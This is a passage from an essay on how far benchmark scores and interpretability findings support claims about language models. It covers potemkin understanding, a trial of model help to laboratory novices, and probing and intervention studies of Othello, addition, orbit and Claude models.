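The exam's reliability therefore depends on the list of human mistakes. A model might accept any three-line poem with no line longer than seven syllables. It would correctly reject the test poem but wrongly accept one with lines of three, four and three syllables. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. Keystones are valid for language models if the models' possible interpretations are the same as people's.

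They distinguish this assumption from ordinary sampling. A model that gets 95 per cent of a random set of exam questions right should get about 95 per cent on another random set from the same source. But it may not be able to do the other things that a person with that mark can do.

To find out whether it does, they asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2 per cent of the time. Where the definition was right, they then asked the model to use the concept in three ways:

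| Task | Reported failure rate | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example | 0.55, where 1 is guessing | Wrong about 27 per cent of the time |
| Produce an example | 0.40 | Wrong 40 per cent of the time |
| Change something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 | Wrong 40 per cent of the time |

GPT-4o, for instance, clearly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then wrote lines that didn't follow it, and recognised that they didn't when asked. When a model had to classify several examples correctly as well as define the concept, its later answers were only modestly more reliable.

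The prediction here was based on the claim that the model understands the concept and so will be able to use it. For these models, it often failed. A teacher may be able to make the same prediction about people without any view of what understanding is, just from having noticed that students who can define a concept can generally use it. That law about students broke down when it was extended to a different population, language models. One can accept the result whether one thinks that the models lacked understanding or only that the law didn't cover them.

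It is less clear how much worse models are than people. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they don't report how often people who defined a concept correctly failed the same tasks. Students who can define a Shakespearean sonnet don't always write a good one. The seven models are also old by now, so the failure rates may not apply to newer ones.

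Their further tests give a reason to doubt that "lack of understanding" is one thing. In the first, a model produced an example and then judged, in a separate conversation, whether it was an example. In the second, a model wrote and answered new questions related to one it had got right, then marked answers to them. Claude 3.5 had one of the highest rates of inconsistency in the first test (0.61, where 1 is guessing) but the lowest failure rate in the second (0.36). OpenAI's o3-mini had the lowest rate in the first (0.03) but a much higher rate than Claude in the second (0.66). The two tests put these models in opposite orders, much as eating and bar pressing did with Miller's brain-damaged and normal rats. "Understanding" therefore shouldn't be used to predict a model's result on one of these tests from its result on the other.

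### From benchmarks to a laboratory

Concern about AI and biological weapons depends on a longer extrapolation of this kind. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that leading models had outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge, laboratory planning and troubleshooting. It also reports that researchers and policy experts worried that such models could help beginners acquire skills with both useful and harmful applications.

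None of the licences clearly supported a forecast of how much the models would help beginners in the laboratory. The written questions weren't a sample of laboratory work, and nobody had a fitted law relating benchmark scores to what beginners can do there. People who expected a large effect were relying on a property, the models' expert knowledge, and assuming that beginners could put it to use. But beginners may not know what to ask or how to apply the answer, and some laboratory skills are hard to learn from words.

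The researchers tested the effect directly by randomly assigning 153 novices to work in a laboratory with or without language models from mid-2025. They registered their plan in advance, and independent judges decided who had succeeded. In the group with the models, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the group without. Those percentages correspond to four out of 77 people and five out of 76.

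The trial did not show the expected benefit, but the number of people who succeeded differed by only one between the groups. Even if ten of the 77 people using the models had succeeded, about twice the rate of the other group, a standard test would have given a nearly one in five chance of seeing so large a gap if the models had no effect. The trial is therefore evidence against a very large effect on completing the whole sequence, but it does not rule out a moderate one. It is an even weaker basis for forecasts about models released since, which may be better both at biology and at explaining it to beginners.

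The trial also did not show that the benchmark scores were wrong. A model can correctly answer a question that experts fail to answer, and a beginner using it can still contaminate the sample. Suppose a step succeeds only if the model knows what to do, the beginner asks the right question and the beginner carries out the answer properly. If these have independent chances of 90, 50 and 30 per cent, the step succeeds 13.5 per cent of the time. A perfect score on the biology benchmark would raise this to 15 per cent, while a beginner who learned to ask the right question every time would raise it to 27 per cent.

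## Looking inside the model: can a posited state be found?

People who predict a model's behavior from a property they attribute to it, such as a habit of adding column by column, could first check whether the model has that property. MacCorquodale and Meehl asked only that a hypothetical construct be compatible with what is known at the next lower level. They could hardly have asked for more, since physiologists in 1948 could record from very few nerve cells at once and had only crude ways of changing their activity. Anyone who has a language model's weights can record every activation, change some of them mid-calculation, and rerun the same input with everything else unchanged. So it seems fair to demand more of someone who claims that an AI model contains a map or a plan, who should at least be able to say what would count as finding it.

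The search is hard even with complete records. A large model computes a huge number of unlabeled activations for each word. Companies also keep the weights of many leading models private, so a law firm choosing a model usually couldn't look inside it.

### Reading a state and changing it

We can reasonably say that someone has observed a posited state if:

1. People can read it from the activations, including on inputs they did not use to build the reader.
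2. Changing it changes the model's behaviour in the way the claim implies.
3. The claim correctly predicts behaviour that nobody used in finding the state.

*Probing* is the usual way to read a state. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network that reads lists of chess moves tracks whose turn it is. She records 500 activations at each of several thousand points in known games, then trains a small program, called a probe, to predict whose turn it is from them. The simplest kind, a *linear* probe, multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and outputs "White" if the total is above zero. If the probe is right 99 per cent of the time on new games, the activations contain the information.

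But the probe may compute some of the result itself instead of reading it from the model's activations. In a game where players take turns, a powerful enough probe could compute whose turn it is from any information in the activations about how many moves have been played. Researchers therefore keep probes simple and try the same kind of probe on an untrained network, whose activations also carry some information about the input.

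Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses what the probe reads. A laptop's warm case shows that it has been working hard, but cooling the case won't change its calculations. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, point out that when ordinary probes can read many different states from the same activations, they can't show which of those states the model uses.

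*Intervention* addresses this. The researcher alters the activations so that the probe would read "Black" instead of "White", then lets the network finish. If the network now outputs a move for Black, the altered state affects its behaviour. Neal Miller intervened similarly when he injected salt solution into cats' brains, but he couldn't set a cat's thirst to a chosen level without affecting the rest of its brain. A clumsy change to a network can also break it, so a good experiment includes a random change of the same size for comparison and checks that the behaviour changes as the claim predicts instead of just getting worse.

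### A board inside an Othello network

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network, of the same general kind as a language model, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap between their own. The network was given neither the board nor the rules. After training on millions of randomly generated games, it almost never predicted an illegal move.

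The model could have learned which moves tend to follow which, or it could have been tracking the discs. Li and colleagues trained probes to read from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got about a fifth of the squares wrong. Slightly more complicated probes got only 1.7 per cent wrong, compared with about 26 per cent on an untrained network.

Li and colleagues then altered the activations so that the probe would read one disc as the other colour. If the network uses this state to choose moves, it should now propose the moves that are legal on the altered board. Its proposals differed from those moves by an average of about 2.7 squares before the intervention and 0.1 afterwards. The method also worked for boards that no legal game can produce, for which the network can't have memorised what usually comes next.

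This strongly supports the claim that the network has a state corresponding to the board and uses it to choose moves. As MacCorquodale and Meehl allowed for libido, it is enough for something at the lower level to have the right formal relations, even if it looks nothing like a board.

The linear probes had failed because the researchers had labelled each disc as black or white. In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg showed that linear probes work very well if each disc is labelled as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A failed probe is therefore fairly weak evidence that a state is missing, since the researcher may have looked for it under the wrong description.

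More ambitious claims about the network have less support. In 2024 Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and others argued that it works out the board from many local rules, each covering a few squares, rather than from one general procedure. Vafa and colleagues also trained Othello networks further on new tasks, and found that the networks tended to generalise by which moves were legal next rather than by the board itself. Boards with different discs on them can allow the same moves, so a network that groups boards by their legal moves could easily confuse a winning board with a losing one. Someone who had heard that the network "has a model of the board" might therefore be wrong to expect it to learn quickly to say who is winning. Evidence that the network uses a board state to choose moves doesn't establish that it would use the same state for anything else.

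### Adding numbers on dials

A tester who wonders whether a model adds column by column or recalls sums from its training data could also look inside the model. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark did this in 2025 with three medium-sized language models and numbers below 100, and found evidence of a third method.

In these models, the activations for a number place it on a kind of helix. One part grows steadily with the number, and the others move in circles, completing a turn every 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps. The circle of ten works like a dial for the last digit. Each step is 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 8 is at 288. These angles add up to 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180, which is the position of 5, the last digit of 7 + 8 = 15. The steadily growing part and the circle of 100 indicate roughly how large the answer is.

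Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced models' activations for a number with the corresponding point on a fitted helix. This preserved the models' answers better than using other simple curves did, which is good evidence that the models represent numbers on a helix and use this representation when they add. Kantamneni and Tegmark also proposed that the models combine the helices of two numbers into the helix of their sum, but they did not establish exactly how the models do this.

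The proposal suggests mistakes that a tester could look for in a model's answers, without access to its activations. If a model reads the dial for the last digit correctly but is slightly off on the larger one, it might answer 63 for 41 + 32, which is wrong by ten. People who add by column also make errors of ten when they forget to carry, but this sum has nothing to carry.

However, the finding covers small numbers. It gives no direct reason to expect a model to get thirty-digit sums right. Word problems are even further from what it covers, because the model must first identify what to add. People who call a model "good at mathematics" usually mean much more than the helix could explain.

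### Orbits without forces

Vafa and colleagues tested a claim about a richer state without relying on probes of the activations. They trained a network on simulated solar systems, giving it the positions of the planets and the sun at regular intervals. It learned to predict the planets' paths accurately, even in systems it had not seen. Kepler could also predict orbits, because he knew that planets move in ellipses, but he couldn't explain them by forces as Newton later did. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the network had learned about those forces as well as the orbits.

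Their idea was that a network reveals how it represents the world by how it generalises from a few examples. The method is easiest to explain for Othello. They give each possible board a label of 0 or 1 at random, train the network on a small set of labelled games *D*, and see how it labels other games. If φ(*x*) is the board that a list of moves *x* leads to, and *m_D*(*x*) is the label the network gives it, the two measures are

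respecting state = probability that *m_D*(*x*) = *m_D*(*x*′), given that φ(*x*) = φ(*x*′)

distinguishing state = probability that *m_D*(*x*) ≠ *m_D*(*x*′), given that φ(*x*) ≠ φ(*x*′)

An ideal learner that classified games by their boards would always give the same label to two games that reach the same board, so it would score 1 on respecting state. Two different boards get different random labels half the time, so it would score about 0.5 on distinguishing state. Both measures are necessary because a network that labelled everything 0 would also score 1 on respecting state, but 0 on distinguishing it.

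For the planets, the state consists of continuous quantities such as relative position, velocity and mass, so Vafa and colleagues compared the network's generalisations with those of a learner that had the true state. The network showed little tendency to generalise in the Newtonian way. Vafa and colleagues also trained it on a few examples of the force on a planet, which by Newton's law is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The network predicted the forces poorly. When they searched for the formula that best described its predictions, they got nonsensical laws of gravity, which differed between parts of the data.

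These results count against the claim that the network had a Newtonian state it would apply to new physics problems. They don't rule out that something in its activations corresponds to force. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up study, describes the finding as a failure of forces to emerge in the network's internal representations, which is a slightly stronger claim than a test of how the network generalises can support.

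The network also had little need to represent forces during training. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another, which is tiny, so each planet followed an ellipse, as Kepler described. A network could predict a planet's path from the shape of the ellipse alone. The orbits don't imply forces, just as PV = K doesn't imply particles. *From Kepler to Newton* calls the reason for the failure unclear and argues that a network's inductive biases, the kinds of pattern it tends to learn from limited data, guide which world model it acquires. If so, the negative result may depend on how Vafa and colleagues set up and trained the network, and another network of the same general type might do better.

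Vafa and colleagues also found that models with higher scores on their test did better when trained for new tasks that depend on the same world model. This is a practical reason to test for a state. Accuracy on the original task could not have given the same information, since the orbit network was accurate and still got the forces wrong.

### Words that a model has ready

The Othello and orbit networks each did only one kind of task. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a state that general-purpose models use in many tasks. They worked mainly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and began by looking for concepts that the model was ready to put into words, whether or not it did so.

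They called their method the Jacobian lens. A language model processes text in layers, and a small change to its activations at one layer makes some words slightly more likely, either immediately or later in the text. Gurnee and colleagues measured these effects over a thousand texts and averaged them:

*J_ℓ* = average of ∂*h*_final,*t*′ / ∂*h_ℓ,t*

Here *h_ℓ,t* stands for the activations at layer *ℓ* and position *t* in the text, and *h*_final,*t*′ for those at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. Averaging removes effects specific to one text. Multiplying activations by *J_ℓ*, then applying the step that normally produces the model's next word, gives a ranked list of words that those activations tend to make the model produce. Each word also has its own direction in the activations, which researchers can strengthen, weaken or swap for another.

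Gurnee and colleagues asked a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in the lens at the middle layers, though it was in neither the question nor the answer. When they swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this with fifty questions that required an unstated intermediate step. The swap produced the answer that fit the new concept 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

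Gurnee and colleagues chose the directions for their effect on the model's words, so that effect alone is unsurprising. But they did not design the lens to find steps in a chain of inference, so the change from 8 to 6 is evidence of something beyond what they used to construct it. They also considered whether the direction for "spider" might just contain a little of the direction for "8". If it did, exchanging the intermediate concepts and exchanging the answers should work at the same layers, but exchanging the intermediate concepts took effect about 17 per cent earlier.

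Anthropic invited outside comments, which appear in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One commentator, Neel Nanda, had worked on the Othello network and now leads a team at Google DeepMind. He reproduced the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, which has public weights. In some of the prompts he looked at, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, so the evidence for a separate intermediate step is weaker there. He still found the case for some kind of working memory overwhelming.

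### A readable pattern that the model doesn't use

Reading a state from a model does not show which tasks depend on it, as an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues illustrates. They gave the model passages in Spanish, and the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages. They then swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside the model. The model called the language French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected when a French sentence interrupted the text.

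For the last two tasks, the label was readable but unused, so the model must have relied on other information about the language. "The model knows that the passage is in Spanish" may therefore refer to at least two states, and a researcher who changed only one of them could get opposite results on different tasks. Researchers usually answer the objection that a readable pattern may be unused by intervening on the pattern, but an intervention establishes use only for the tasks where it is tried.

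The lens also misses things. It can name only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, usually a word or part of a word. When Gurnee and colleagues exchanged countries across questions about capitals, languages and continents, the answers often changed accordingly, but exchanging number words worked poorly. They suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers elsewhere, or may represent them in a way that doesn't match the number words. A helix like the one Kantamneni and Tegmark found could be such a representation, though they studied other models. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) report that their modified lens is significantly better at reading the correct intermediate concepts, which also suggests that the original misses some.

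### Does this find reasoning?

Freiesleben objected that researchers had mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours, such as addition, not for anything as broad as reasoning. That fairly describes the Othello and addition results. Gurnee and colleagues come closer to answering this objection because they also suppressed the contents of the lens in general. At each position in the text, they removed the ten strongest lens directions over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. They then tested Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks.

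The model did about as well as before at judging a text's sentiment, finding answers in a passage, and answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions. It did much worse at questions with an unstated intermediate step, analogies, translation, summaries and writing sonnets, and on these it fell well below the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Two other results count against the explanation that suppression only spoils a word here and there, which would harm a sonnet more than a multiple-choice answer. The questions with an intermediate step have very short answers, yet accuracy on them fell almost to zero under the heaviest suppression. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, suppression harmed the model's performance much less when it wrote out its working, which takes many words, than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps replaced what the model would otherwise have had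 to hold internally.

Here a single intervention lowered the scores on several tasks together, which supports the claim that the tasks depend on a shared internal resource. Correlations between benchmarks could not have provided this evidence. The boys Spearman studied, for example, might have done well in several subjects for many different reasons.

However, that resource doesn't correspond well to what people call reasoning. Translation depends on it, while MMLU, which some researchers have described as a test of general intelligence, hardly does. GSM8K depends on it more when the model answers directly than when it writes out its working, so two "reasoning" scores on the same problems could reflect largely different processes. The evidence is strong that the model holds unstated intermediate results and uses them in later steps, but these experiments give little support to the claim that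 it has a single attribute of reasoning that all reasoning tests measure.

Borsboom and colleagues would also require differences in the attribute to cause differences in scores between models. Suppression doesn't establish that. A power cut stops all the lifts in a building, but the electricity supply is probably not why one lift is normally slower than another. Researchers would have to measure how this resource differs between intact models and show that those differences affect the models' scores.

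The phrase "global workspace" carries surplus meaning because it comes from a theory of human consciousness, in which the brain makes a few selected contents available to many specialised processes at once. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped to develop that theory, call the discovery a landmark but list important differences between the model and people. For example, the model seems to hold about 25 active concepts at a time, many of them related, whereas people can usually hold three or four items in working memory. In a later test, a model's performance fell only moderately when it did two things at once, although someone who took the name literally might expect it to have great difficulty, as people do.

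Researchers can accept the experiments without accepting the name. Nanda is persuaded that models store intermediate results in this way, but doesn't offer a strong opinion on the comparison with a global workspace. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show mathematically that the lens favours what they call coherent features. They argue that this explains the earlier results, but take no position on whether these features are related to a global workspace.

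Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict whether an arbitrary task will depend on these representations. Even tests of factual recall differ. Suppressing the representations barely changed scores on MMLU but lowered them on TriviaQA, a general knowledge test in which the model has to produce the answer itself. So a law firm that knew its model had such a working memory still wouldn't know whether finding risky clauses depends on it. Someone could suppress the memory and see whether the model finds fewer of them, but that would require testing the model on contracts.
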